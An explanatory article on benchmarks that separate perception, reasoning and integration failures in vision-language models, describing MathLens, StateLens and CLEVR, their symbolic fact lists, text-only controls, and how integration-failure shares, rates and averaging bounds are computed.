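# Separating perception, reasoning and integration failures in vision-language models with symbolic ground truth

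## What does it mean to say a model failed to see, to reason or to combine?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Leading commercial chatbots work this way, as do many smaller models whose weights anyone can download. In a typical design, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the question. People use these models to read charts, solve geometry problems from diagrams and answer questions about photographs. A wrong answer alone does not show why the model failed. Researchers have therefore built tests around images for which they have a complete list of facts, so they can check separately whether a model reads the image correctly and whether it can solve the problem when given the facts.

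*Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a bar chart and the question "What is the sum of bars A and B?" as an illustration. Bar A is 37 and bar B is 52, so the right answer is 89. Three hypothetical models all answer 87. Model 1 misread bar B as 50 but added correctly. Model 2 read both bars correctly but added wrong. Model 3 gives the correct heights when asked for them, and answers 89 when asked in plain text to add 37 and 52, but answers 87 when shown the chart with the original question. A grader who has only the final answers marks all three wrong and cannot tell them apart.

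### The tests and the failures they separate

In the full task, the model receives the image and the original question, with no facts supplied as text. The other tests vary what the model receives. To find the cause of an error on the full task, an evaluator has to know exactly what the image states. A symbolic specification is a machine-readable list of everything the image states, such as the data table behind a chart or the set of geometric relations in a diagram. An atomic fact is one indivisible entry in that list, such as "bar A is 37".

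| Test | What the model receives | In the chart example |
|---|---|---|
| Full task | The image and the question | The chart, with "What is the sum of A and B?" |
| Perception probe | The image and a question about one atomic fact | The chart, with "How high is bar A?" |
| Extraction test | The image and a request for all the facts the question needs | The chart, with "Write down the values of A and B" |
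| Text-only control | The question, with the true facts in place of the image | "A is 37 and B is 52. What is their sum?" |
| Blind baseline | The question alone | "What is the sum of A and B?" |

A perception failure is a full-task error on a question where the model also fails to recover the needed facts from the image (Model 1). A reasoning failure is a full-task error where the model recovers the facts but fails the text-only control (Model 2). An integration failure is a full-task error where the model recovers the facts and passes the text-only control (Model 3). Wang, Dong and colleagues call this a composition failure.

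The blind baseline serves another purpose, which is to check that a question needs its image at all. In Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark of 522 questions about what photographs and videos imply, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Older benchmarks do much worse on this check. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five models the bare questions of 18 benchmarks. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a widely used set of university-level questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports a similar figure for a single model: GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly with no image. A right answer to such a question is no evidence of seeing. (Yuan and colleagues call their blind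 baseline "text-only", which invites confusion with the text-only control, where the model does get the facts.)

### What averages leave open

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so the three answers of 87 lower it by the same amount. Separate accuracies for reading and solving are also not enough to determine whether a model failed to see, to reason or to combine.

Wang, Dong and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 1,077 chart questions. It failed the extraction test on 18.9% of them, failed to solve 13.2% from the true facts and answered 36.5% incorrectly from the chart. From these rates alone, between 4.4% and 36.5% of the questions could be integration failures, where the model passes the first two tests but fails the full task. The share is lowest if the extraction and solving failures fall on different questions and the model also got all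 of those questions wrong on the full task. Those failures then account for 18.9 + 13.2 = 32.1 of the 36.5 points, leaving 4.4. The share is highest if they all fall on questions the model still answered correctly from the chart, which can happen when a question asks only which bar is taller and a rough reading is enough. They then account for none of the full-task errors, and all 36.5 points are integration failures.

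Based on the three averages alone, the figure could be anywhere from 4.4% to 36.5%. Wang, Dong and colleagues matched the three results question by question and found that it was 14.7%.

### Why the cause matters

Someone who wants to repair a model needs to know which part is broken, because a sharper image encoder will not help Model 2 and more arithmetic practice will not help Model 1. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) attributed 67.0% of a model's errors to poor perception, often in cases where the algebra was correct. The researchers blamed the usual reinforcement-learning objective, which does not reward the model for grounding its response in the image. They added a term that pushes the model's output to differ when they mask the visual input. A fix that requires no training may work for Model 3. When Wang, Dong and colleagues had five models write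 down the chart values and then answer from their own text, without the image, accuracy rose by 11.6 to 25.0 points over direct answering.

A repair that fixes some misreadings may not fix others. Guo and colleagues ran several models inside agent software that let them inspect the image again. Across the pooled runs, missed visual cues fell from 154 to 110. Zooming in on a flat image does not recover depth, and errors in which a model mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in depth barely changed, from 102 to 101.

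The cause of a model's errors also affects what its benchmark score means. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of coloured-grid puzzles solved by inferring a rule from a few examples, and AI laboratories cite scores on it as evidence of general reasoning. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that models fail such puzzles mostly because they can't make out the objects. On three datasets in this style, they had a model describe each image in isolation, so that no description could give away the rule, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. Their best evidence comes from ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects switch on a light. LLaVA-1.5, a weak model, scored 22% unaided and 82.5% with descriptions written by GPT-4o, which itself scored 93%. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the inference once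 GPT-4o had described the images.

Their other results are harder to interpret. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller grids, GPT-4o's score rose from 8.05% to 20.13% when it wrote the descriptions itself, and Wang, Huang and colleagues credit the whole gain to better perception. But a model that can write accurate descriptions on request has recovered the facts, so by the definitions above some of the repaired errors look like integration failures. The researchers also read samples of reasoning traces and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. However, they assigned each error to the earliest step that went wrong, so a misreading followed by bad logic counts only as a perception failure. The models are now old and the 80% figure can't be assumed to hold for current ones, but the warning about what the scores measure doesn't depend on that figure.

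### Where the method comes from

Recording the facts behind an image predates today's models. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built *CLEVR* to find out whether the visual question-answering systems of the time suffered from poor recognition, poor reasoning or something else. Their software sampled scenes of three to ten simple objects, rendered a picture of each scene and stored it as a scene graph, a list of the objects with their attributes and spatial relations. Every question came with a small program that gives the answer when run on the scene graph. For "How many red things are there?", the program filters for red and then counts. They pointed out that the graph could replace a system's vision and give it "perfect sight", which is the idea behind the text-only control. They also ran blind baselines. A network that received only the question scored about 12.5% on colours, which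 is chance with eight colours, but 42% on counting, a sign that some bias remained in the counting questions.

One of their results looks like an early example of Model 3. The best system reached 93% on questions about an attribute of an object located by one spatial relation, but every system scored about 50%, which is chance level, when asked whether two objects shared an attribute. Johnson and colleagues suspected that the systems lacked short-term memory. But these scores are averages over different questions, so they don't show that a system had correctly read the two objects it failed to compare. *DDRprog* (2018) noted that clever architectures had quickly solved CLEVR.

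When general-purpose vision-language models arrived, researchers began reading samples of their wrong answers and sorting them by apparent cause, but the categories differ between papers. *MMMU* (2023) did this for 150 errors of GPT-4V, and *CMMMU* (2024), a Chinese counterpart, for over 150. *Can MLLMs Reason in Multimodality?* (2025), which introduced the EMMA benchmark, sorted 106 errors of OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. *VisioMath* (2025) sorted errors on mathematics questions whose answer options are figures.

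| Analysis | Model | Perception | Reasoning | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MMMU* | GPT-4V | 35% | 26% | Lack of knowledge 29% |
| *CMMMU* | GPT-4V | 26% | 26% | Lack of knowledge 22%, refusals, annotation errors |
| *Can MLLMs Reason in Multimodality?* | o1 | 30% | 9% (textual only) | Visual reasoning 53%, lack of knowledge 8% |
| *VisioMath* | GLM-4.5V | 34% | 20% | Image-text misalignment 36%, lack of knowledge 10% |
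| Guo and colleagues | 24 models | 53% | 5% | Latent inference (what the scene implies) 41% |

Papers use similar labels for errors but apply them by different rules. *MMMU* classes a misreading that comes from missing specialist knowledge as lack of knowledge. *CMMMU* counts some errors that began with a misperception as reasoning errors. Guo and colleagues class the failure to notice a decisive visual cue, their largest single cause at 21%, as latent inference, though another labeller might well call it perception. *MathVerse* (2024) separates calculation errors from reasoning errors, which moves Model 2 to a different column.

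So findings like that of *MMMU-Pro* (2024) are hard to interpret. In this harder version of MMMU, reasoning errors made up 46% of all errors, compared with 26% in the original. But the questions had changed, and so had the model, from GPT-4V to GPT-4o. The sample was 60 errors, which alone gives the 46% a margin of error of about 13 points either way. *MMMU-Pro* also counts trouble integrating visual and textual information as a perception error.

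Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn About When They Learn About Multimodal Reasoning*, object to hand-labelled analyses because the categories have no standard definition, annotators differ, and the work is so costly that it usually covers one model and soon goes out of date. They also object that a labeller infers the cause of an error from the model's written reasoning without testing that cause. This last objection is decisive for Model 3, because a labeller cannot tell from a single wrong answer of 87 that the model would have read both bars and added them correctly if asked separately.

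Researchers had already found a way to catch such cases in text-only language models. In 2022 Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions that chain two facts, and found that the models often knew both facts but still got the chained question wrong. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of chained questions a model gets wrong among those where it gets every single step right. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write the steps as functions, where *f* takes a book to its author and *g* takes an author to a birth year. A model may correctly identify John Boyne as the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and 1971 as his birth year, yet fail to get from the title to 1971.

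Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap again on newer models, prompting them to give only the answer. In the Llama 3 family it fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. Models that reason before answering had smaller gaps, but the difference varied. The gap was 18% for o4-mini against 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 against 41% for DeepSeek-V3. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) attributes the gap to pretraining, with no role for model size. In its experiments, three sizes of GPT-2 recalled single facts 93 to 94% of the time but chained two of them only 1% of the time. The largest had 774 million parameters, however, and the Llama results suggest that size does help somewhat beyond that range.

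With images, the evaluator must first establish which facts the model got from the picture. Chung and colleagues combined earlier approaches in MathLens, a set of 926 geometry problems from October 2025. They generate each problem's diagram, perception probes and text version from one symbolic specification, much as CLEVR generated its scenes. Like Press and colleagues, they look for problems where a model passes the tests of each part but fails the full task. They describe integration as selecting the relevant perceptual evidence and applying it within reasoning, but they count the full-task errors that remain when a model has passed both the probes and the text-only control. The count matches the description only if the probes cover every fact the question needs and the text poses the same problem as the diagram.

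## How is a test built in which every fact in the image is known?

To build MathLens, Chung and colleagues start with a complete list of facts for each problem and draw the image from it. For StateLens, published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues start with images whose underlying data has already been recorded. They pick facts they can check and write new questions about them, including the chart questions that produced the 14.7% figure.

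### From a list of facts to a geometry problem

The facts in MathLens come from FormalGeo-7K, a collection of 6,981 plane geometry problems at about the level of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The problems were drawn from older datasets (Geometry3K, GeoQA and GeoQA+) and online sources. In *FormalGeo* (2023), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues translated them into a formal language with 88 predicates and 196 theorems. A predicate applied to named points states one fact, as in Perpendicular(AB, BC). According to *FGeo-TP* (2024), which describes a solver for the same collection, annotating the problem statements took about 700 person-hours, or six minutes per problem. CLEVR's randomly sampled scenes needed no such annotation, but the work let MathLens use problems that people wrote for students.

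Chung and colleagues represent each problem by a set of facts *S* and a query operator *φ*, which specifies what to find. The answer is *f*(*φ*, *S*), the result of applying the operator to the facts. In a made-up problem in the same style, *S* contains three facts: ABC is a triangle, AB equals AC, and angle ABC is 50 degrees. The operator *φ* is "compute angle BAC". Because AB equals AC, angle ACB is also 50 degrees, so the answer is 180 − 50 − 50 = 80 degrees.

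FormalGeo's solver can check a derivation like this one mechanically. It starts from the known facts and applies theorems (here, that base angles are equal and that the angles of a triangle sum to 180 degrees) to derive new facts until it reaches the goal. For MathLens, this check confirms that *S* contains enough information to answer the question.

Chung and colleagues use *S* and *φ* to generate a diagram, a text description, a question and a set of probes. The table shows what happens to one fact, that angle ABC is 50 degrees.

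| Product | What becomes of the fact |
|---|---|
| Diagram | The label "50°" at corner B |
| Text description | "Angle ABC is 50 degrees", alongside a sentence for every other fact in *S* |
| Perception probe | "Which angle measures 50 degrees? A. ABC B. BAC" |
| Question | Left out, because the diagram already shows it: "What is angle BAC?" |

Fixed templates turn each symbolic fact into a sentence. For example, EqualLength(AB, CD) always becomes "Segment AB is equal in length to segment CD". This makes the prose dull, but it rules out paraphrases that add or drop a fact. The 926 problems have about seven probes each, one for every fact.

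Each probe offers two options in random order. Chung and colleagues also tried four options. Their main conclusions stayed the same, but the weaker models became more likely to choose an option because of its position or to be misled by a distractor. Even with only two options, the wrong one must be chosen carefully. In the made-up problem, "ACB" would be a bad distractor because angle ACB also measures 50 degrees, although this isn't marked in the diagram. Two of the researchers therefore answered the questions and probes and discarded any problem on which their answer differed from the stored one.

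### From facts to coordinates

A list of facts does not determine where the points go on the page. Zhang and colleagues note that formalizing a diagram calls for a reversible mapping between the drawing and its description, and MathLens relies on the direction from description to drawing. Its software translates each fact into an equation about coordinates. If A is at (a₁, a₂), B at (b₁, b₂) and C at (c₁, c₂), then Perpendicular(AB, BC) becomes

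(a₁ − b₁)(c₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂)(c₂ − b₂) = 0.

This is the usual condition for a right angle at B. With B at (0, 0), A at (0, 3) and C at (4, 0), both products are zero and the equation holds. If A is at (1, 3) instead, the left side is 4, so the program has to move at least one point.

A whole problem gives a system of such equations, which usually has no closed-form solution. A standard numerical optimizer places the points at random and adjusts them to reduce the error in the equations. If it hasn't found a solution after ten random starts, the researchers drop the problem. Otherwise, a plotting program draws the points, lines, arcs and labels.

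Coordinates can satisfy every equation and still make a useless picture, with two points on top of each other or a label hidden behind a line. So the same two researchers screened all the candidates by hand, and only 56.0% passed. They rejected 23.3% of candidates for invalid diagrams, 18.2% for poor-looking ones, and about 1% for problems with the question, its text or its probes. They agreed on 95.8% of pass-or-fail decisions. If the 926 problems are everything that passed, about 1,650 candidates reached this stage, so MathLens is a fairly small and selected part of FormalGeo-7K. It probably over-represents figures that are easy to draw cleanly.

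The textbook problems already had diagrams, but a model may have seen them in training, and redrawing them removes that advantage. The new drawings also needn't be to scale, as is common in mathematics competitions. In one example an obtuse angle looks acute, so a model can't estimate the answer from how the angle looks and has to rely on the labels and marks.

### Making the diagram necessary

Textbook questions often repeat what the diagram shows. For example, "In triangle ABC, AB = AC and angle ABC is 50 degrees. Find angle BAC" can be answered without the diagram. MathLens takes the set of facts stated in the original question, removes those the diagram also shows, and turns the rest, together with *φ*, back into a sentence. The example becomes "What is angle BAC?", which can't be answered without the diagram or its text description.

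Chung and colleagues fault MathVerse, the closest earlier benchmark, for not controlling this overlap. MathVerse also presents its problems in several mixtures of text and image, but its text versions leave out some geometric relations. A model that fails on an incomplete text version may lack a fact it needs, so the failure isn't evidence of bad reasoning.

Having *S* in symbolic form also makes it easy to change the picture without changing the answer. Each MathLens problem comes with eight diagrams: the published one, the plain redrawing and six modified redrawings.

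| Modification | What changes |
|---|---|
| Flip | The figure is a mirror image, with readable labels |
| Rotate | The figure turns, with upright labels |
| Rename | New letters replace the old ones, such as X, Y, Z for A, B, C |
| Add lines | One to three random lines join existing points |
| Add shapes | One to three random triangles or quadrilaterals appear |
| Merge | Another problem's diagram appears alongside, with revised labels |

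A modification turns *S* into a new set *S*′ for which *f*(*φ*, *S*′) = *f*(*φ*, *S*). Flipping and rotating preserve every length and angle. Added lines and shapes introduce new facts without removing any, and the derivation of the 80 degrees uses only the old ones. Renaming also requires changing the letters in the question. If any of the eight versions turned out badly, the researchers discarded the whole problem.

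The test checks whether a model gives the same answer to all versions of a diagram. Each version still looks like an ordinary diagram, as a rotated triangle does. Blurring the image or adding noise would be simpler, but Chung and colleagues argue that models often change their answers merely because such images look abnormal.

The paper has gone through several versions, and Wang and colleagues list it as accepted for NeurIPS 2026. The February 2026 version warned that the errors it called integration errors might include perceptual failures that the probes had missed. The newer version calls them "multimodal-specific" errors and makes the stronger claim that they cannot come from an omitted fact, because every fact has a probe and FormalGeo has verified that the facts suffice. That argument seems right about omission, but it doesn't establish that a model which chose correctly between two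 options had read the fact. Outsiders could not yet examine the probes when the newer version appeared, because Chung and colleagues were still preparing to release the data and code.

### Writing the question last

MathLens starts from existing questions, so it needs a formal solver to confirm that the facts are enough to answer them. StateLens gets the same guarantee more easily by choosing the facts before writing the question. Wang and colleagues argue that if the question comes first, a person listing the facts afterwards may leave one out or find the question ambiguous.

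Let *W* be everything on record about an image, such as the full data table behind a chart. Let *q* be the question and *y* its answer. Wang and colleagues split the route from *W* to *y* into two steps:

*y* = *φ*(*q*, *z*), where *z* = *g*(*q*, *W*).

The function *g* picks out the facts that *q* needs, without doing any calculation on them. The result, *z*, is called the task state. The function *φ* then computes the answer from *z*. (MathLens instead uses *φ* for the operation the question asks for, not the function that carries it out.) For the sum of bars A and B, *g* returns the pair (37, 52) and *φ* adds them to get 89. The answer depends on the chart only through *z*, so anyone who has *q* and *z* can compute it without the image.

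To build a chart question, the software goes through the following steps:

1. It takes a chart from ChartQA, an existing benchmark, and compares each cell of the source table with the value in a separate annotation of the chart. It keeps a cell if the two values differ by no more than 0.01%, with a tiny fixed allowance for values near zero.
2. It picks one pair of the remaining cells using a hash, a fixed scrambling function, so that nobody's judgement affects the choice.
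3. It inserts the two labels into templates that ask which value is larger, what the difference is, and what the sum is. The two values become *z*, and the software computes each answer from them.

The test has 1,077 questions, three for each of 359 charts. Wang and colleagues also trained models on questions of this kind, so every set has a training split.

For CLEVR, the software combines two counting questions about the same scene into one that requires comparing, subtracting or adding the two counts. A smaller collection, called Mixture, contains four families of harder questions.

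| Set | Task state *z* | Question | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Two chart values | Compare, subtract or add them | 9,993 | 1,077 |
| CLEVR | Two counts | Compare, subtract or add them | 158,226 | 33,723 |
| Mixture: arithmetic | Three chart values | For example, (a + b) − c | 1,000 | 291 |
| Mixture: lookup | Three series at two positions (six values) | Which series is largest at P, and what is its value at Q? | 1,000 | 215 |
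| Mixture: ranking | Counts for three groups of objects | Which group has the middle count? | 1,000 | 400 |
| Mixture: colour sets | The colours present in two groups | Which colours do they share, or which are only in one? | 1,000 | 400 |

The check against two sources is more convincing for charts than for CLEVR. A chart's table and annotation are separate records, so a typing error in one would show up as a disagreement. For CLEVR, the software reruns each counting question's program on the scene graph and keeps the question if the result matches the official answer. But Johnson and colleagues' software produced the official answer by running the same program on the same graph. Agreement therefore shows that the new program runner works, but is little evidence that the graph matches the picture. This is probably harmless, since CLEVR's pictures are generated from the graphs.

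A bigger difficulty with the CLEVR set is that the facts in its task state are two finished counts, not a list of objects. To produce one of those counts, a model may have to find a particular cube, work out which objects are to its left, keep the red ones and count them. Many people would call some of that reasoning, but StateLens classifies a mistake at any of these steps as an extraction failure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B extracted the task state correctly for 81.1% of the chart questions but only 56.3% of the CLEVR questions, and it isn't clear how much of that gap comes from worse perception.

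### The whole description or only the needed facts

The text-only controls of MathLens and StateLens supply different amounts of text. MathLens writes out every fact in *S*. StateLens supplies only *z*.

Suppose the chart with bars A and B has ten bars. A control in the style of MathLens would list all ten heights and ask for the sum of A and B, so the model would have to find the two relevant numbers before adding them. StateLens's prompt repeats the question and then gives the value referenced first as 37 and the value referenced second as 52. The model only has to add these two numbers, without ignoring the other eight bars or matching the names A and B to their heights.

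The same weakness can therefore be classified differently in each test. For example, a model may read single values well and add well but struggle to pick the right two numbers out of ten. In a MathLens-style test, it passes the probes because each one specifies which fact to look for. It then fails the text-only control, so its full-task errors count as reasoning failures. In StateLens, it passes the text-only control but struggles with the extraction test, which gives the full question and asks for only the two values it refers to. Its errors therefore count as perception failures.

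There is some evidence that picking out the relevant facts is difficult in geometry. In *GeoBench*, Feng and colleagues broke geometric problem-solving into six formally verified tasks, ranging from extracting attributes to correcting logical errors. They found that two skills, filtering out irrelevant premises and breaking a problem into sub-goals, had a critical influence on whether models solved the final problem. The difficulty of picking out relevant facts is probably modest in MathLens, since a typical problem has only about seven facts and textbook authors rarely include many unnecessary ones. It would be harder with a chart of sixty data points.

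StateLens also leaves some selection to the model. In the lookup family, *z* contains all six values, and the model must still find which series is largest at one position before reading that series' value at the other. *z* must hold everything the answer depends on, including the candidates that a comparison rules out.

The better design depends on what the evaluator means by reasoning. If reasoning includes deciding which facts are relevant, as it does in most real problems, giving the model the whole description is the fairer control. If the evaluator wants to know only whether the model can perform the final operation, giving it the needed facts is enough. An evaluator could measure the selection of relevant facts directly by running both controls on the same questions and taking the gap between the two scores.

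### Which images allow a complete list

Geometry diagrams, charts with a known data table, computer-rendered scenes, board games and logic puzzles all have a symbolic specification or can be given one. A Sudoku is a grid of 81 cells, each empty or holding a digit, and the coloured grids of ARC are arrays of numbers. Chess has a standard one-line notation for positions, but it also records whose turn it is and who may still castle, which a picture of the board doesn't show. An evaluator would have to cut those entries or state them in the question. Otherwise the text would contain more information than the image.

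StateLens shows that charts can have such a formal specification, although Chung and colleagues list them among the kinds of image that don't. It depends on whether someone kept the data used to make the image, and for many charts someone did. A photograph isn't made from a table of data. The facts about a street scene could be listed indefinitely, and people would disagree about some of them, such as whether a car is "near" a tree. For a supplementary set of 107 problems from other domains, Chung and colleagues had to use descriptions that a model drafted and people corrected.

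Using only images that can be fully specified limits what a test can show. Sun, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Math Blind* that diagrams are symbolic and entirely artificial, and that they challenge models in different ways than natural images do. A model might read tick marks and angle labels perfectly but misjudge depth or overlook a half-hidden object in a photograph, or the reverse. So a breakdown of errors on MathLens is evidence about diagrams, and the proportions may differ for photographs.

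The questions are artificial too. Those in the CLEVR set contain the words "First count query:" and "Second count query:". To test whether their findings held for natural wording, Wang and colleagues took 443 human-written ChartQA questions and annotated the needed facts by hand. They could use only questions whose facts they could identify and write down as named entries. Integration failures made up 23.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's full-task errors on these questions, compared with 40.2% on the constructed ones. For Molmo, another small open model, the share fell from 65.5% to 13.3%. But the models could now also write out their working before answering, and the extraction test was harder because many questions required every candidate value in a comparison. Both changes would tend to reduce the share, so these results do not show how much the artificial wording matters.

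The evidence that MathLens resembles other tests comes from model rankings. Across eight models, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with MathVerse, 0.83 with MathVista and 0.67 with MathVision, all established benchmarks of visual mathematics. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because all eight models derive from Qwen2.5-VL, two of them are about ten times the size of the rest and take the top two places on MathLens, and the established benchmarks also include a lot of geometry.

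## How is each wrong answer assigned to a cause?

After a model has taken the full task, a perception test and the text-only control, an evaluator has three yes/no results for each question. Wang and colleagues give them letters:

- *E* is 1 if the model recovered the needed facts from the image, and 0 otherwise.
- *S* is 1 if the model solved the question from the true facts in text, and 0 otherwise.
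- *D* is 1 if the model answered the full task correctly, and 0 otherwise.

An integration failure, like Model 3's answer of 87, has *E* = 1, *S* = 1 and *D* = 0.

The results depend on how strictly the evaluator scores each test. In StateLens, the extracted values must match the recorded ones exactly, so 12.50 matches 12.5 but 12.4 does not. The values must also be in the same order as in the question, even for sums, where order doesn't affect the answer. When Wang and colleagues accepted reversed pairs for sums and differences, Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed both separate tests on 10 more chart questions, but the number of integration failures stayed the same.

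In MathLens, *E* depends on about seven probes per problem. Chung and colleagues' example of an integration failure is a model that answers every probe correctly, which implies that one wrong probe is enough to make *E* = 0. If a model answers each probe correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would pass all seven on only about 70% of problems (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). So a perception failure in MathLens can mean that the model misread one fact out of seven.

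### Sorting the errors

Three yes/no results have eight possible combinations. The table shows how many of the 1,077 StateLens chart questions fell into each combination for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and which label each benchmark's rules would give that combination.

| Facts recovered (*E*) | Solved from text (*S*) | Full task (*D*) | Questions | MathLens category | StateLens category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
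| No | No | Wrong | 38 | Perception and reasoning | Extraction failure |
| No | Yes | Wrong | 106 | Perception | Extraction failure |
| Yes | No | Wrong | 91 | Reasoning | Solving failure |
| Yes | Yes | Wrong | 158 | Multimodal-specific | Composition failure |
| No | No | Right | 1 | Trivial or rest | None |
| No | Yes | Right | 59 | Trivial or rest | None |
| Yes | No | Right | 12 | Trivial or rest | None |
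| Yes | Yes | Right | 612 | Trivial or rest | None |

The model got 393 questions wrong and 684 right. MathLens has six categories, four for wrong answers and two for right ones. A right answer is "trivial" if the model can also give it from text alone, which seems to mean the question without the diagram. Otherwise it is "rest". A fourth test, the blind baseline, is needed to separate the two kinds of right answer. StateLens has three categories, all for wrong answers.

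The two schemes identify the same errors as integration failures but differ on the 38 questions where the model failed both the extraction test and the text-only control. MathLens puts these in a separate category. StateLens checks extraction first and classifies any error with *E* = 0 as an extraction failure, regardless of the control result.

The order of the checks can change the conclusion. Under the StateLens rule, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 144 perception failures and 91 reasoning failures, so perception looks like the bigger problem. But 38 of those perception failures are questions where the model also fails at reasoning. Checking the text-only control first would count them as reasoning failures, leaving 106 perception failures and 129 reasoning failures, and reasoning would look like the bigger problem. Neither order has a strong justification. A model that misreads a bar and also can't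 add needs both faults fixed, so the separate MathLens category describes these 38 questions better.

StateLens loses little by merging them, because double failures are rare in its data. The 38 are 9.7% of this model's errors, the highest share among the seven model-dataset combinations that Wang and colleagues tested. Double failures are probably much more common in MathLens, where the problems are harder. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved only 38.9% of MathLens problems from the text description, so many of the problems on which it fails a probe are probably ones it couldn't solve from the description either.

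Other researchers have used the same kind of ordered test for questions that need outside knowledge. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, studied questions such as where the insect in a photograph is native to. They arranged their tests as a tree, in which the first failed test determines the label:

1. Does the model recognise what the image shows? It must say yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If it fails, the label is "unknown entity", or "visual-evidence failure" if it recognised the original photograph but not a deliberately degraded copy.
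2. Does it answer the original question correctly? If so, the label is "success".
3. Does it answer correctly when the question names the entity? If so, the label is "unrecallable fact". If not, it is "unknown fact".

In one of their examples, a model said that the insect in a photograph, a pale tussock moth, came from the east coast of North America. The moth is native to Europe and Asia. The model did recognise the moth when asked, so the next step is to ask where the pale tussock moth is native to. If the model answers correctly, the original error would be classed as an unrecallable fact, which is close to an integration failure. However, the model still has the image when the question names the moth, so this isn't quite a text-only control.

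The tree checks recognition before the answer, so a question that fails the recognition check is labeled "unknown entity" even if the model answered it correctly. If StateLens worked this way, the 60 chart questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly after failing extraction would be added to the 144 perception failures. Vo and colleagues warn that their labels record the results of particular tests on a particular model, and don't show that every error has a single cause. The 38 double failures clearly don't have a single cause.

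### Share and rate

There are two common ways to report how many integration failures a model has. The share divides them by all full-task errors. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B this is 158 ÷ 393 = 40.2%. The rate divides them by the jointly solvable questions, the ones on which the model passed both separate tests. There are 158 + 612 = 770 of these, so the rate is 158 ÷ 770 = 20.5%. (The 14.7% given earlier is the same 158 divided by all 1,077 questions.)

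The share measures how much of the model's error comes from integration, so it is the figure to use when deciding what to repair first. The rate measures how often the model fails to combine two things it can do separately, and it has the same form as the compositionality gap that Press and colleagues defined for chained questions in text.

The two can rank the same tasks in opposite orders, as they do for the three operations in the chart questions. The error and jointly solvable counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

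| Operation | Full-task errors | Jointly solvable | Integration failures | Share | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 183 | 201 | 53 | 29.0% | 26.4% |
| Difference | 105 | 276 | 55 | 52.4% | 19.9% |
| Sum | 105 | 293 | 50 | 47.6% | 17.1% |
| All | 393 | 770 | 158 | 40.2% | 20.5% |

Comparison has the lowest share of errors caused by integration, because the model made many more comparison errors for other reasons. But it has the highest rate of integration failure. When the model could read both values and compare them in text, it still failed on the chart more often than it did for sums or differences.

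Integration's share of errors can also rise when integration hasn't changed. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL-7B's arithmetic improved so much that it passed every text-only control and answered the 91 reasoning failures correctly. It would have 302 errors left, and the same 158 integration failures would make up 52.3% of them instead of 40.2%. The integration failure rate would fall to 18.1%, because the jointly solvable questions would grow from 770 to 873. Chung and colleagues report that integration errors make up a growing share of the remaining errors as training improves perception and reasoning. Some such growth would happen even if training had no effect on integration.

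The rate has a different weakness. It covers only the questions where the model passed both tests, and sometimes there are very few. On the harder StateLens questions that combine three chart values, Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed both tests on 26 of 291 questions and got 25 of those wrong on the full task, a rate of 96.2% (95% confidence interval 80.4% to 99.9%). The share on the same questions was 9.2%, because on nearly all the questions it got wrong, the model had also failed a component test. It would be wrong to conclude from the low share that the model combines well, or from the high rate that integration is the main thing to fix.

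Rates are also hard to compare between models because each model has its own set of jointly solvable questions. A model that reads charts poorly may pass the extraction test only on uncluttered charts, so its rate would be measured on easier questions than a stronger model's.

### Limits from the averages alone

Many benchmarks publish only average accuracies, which bound the number of integration failures. These bounds are easy to derive from the counts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

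By definition, every integration failure is a full-task error on a question with *E* = 1 and *S* = 1. There are 393 full-task errors, 873 questions with *E* = 1 and 935 with *S* = 1, so there can be at most 393 integration failures.

The lower limit assumes, as in the earlier calculation, that the extraction and control failures never overlap and always come with a full-task error. Together they then account for 204 + 142 = 346 of the 393 errors, leaving at least 47 integration failures.

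Writing Ē, S̄ and D̄ for the three average accuracies and *ρ* for the proportion of all questions that are integration failures, the general rule is

max(0, Ē + S̄ − D̄ − 1) ≤ *ρ* ≤ min(Ē, S̄, 1 − D̄).

These are called Fréchet bounds. Here they are 0.811 + 0.868 − 0.635 − 1 = 0.044 and 1 − 0.635 = 0.365, the range from 4.4% to 36.5% mentioned earlier. For any three averages, each end of the range is reached by some arrangement of the questions, so no formula based on the averages alone can narrow it.

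The range is wide because this model often fails the separate tests. When the lower limit is above zero and the upper limit is the full-task error rate, the width of the range is the sum of the two failure rates, here 18.9 + 13.2 = 32.1 points. Averages give a narrower range for a model that rarely fails either test. Qwen3.5-9B failed extraction on 11.9% of the chart questions and the control on 0.5%, so its integration failures must be between 22.0% and 34.4% of all questions. The true figure was 24.9%.

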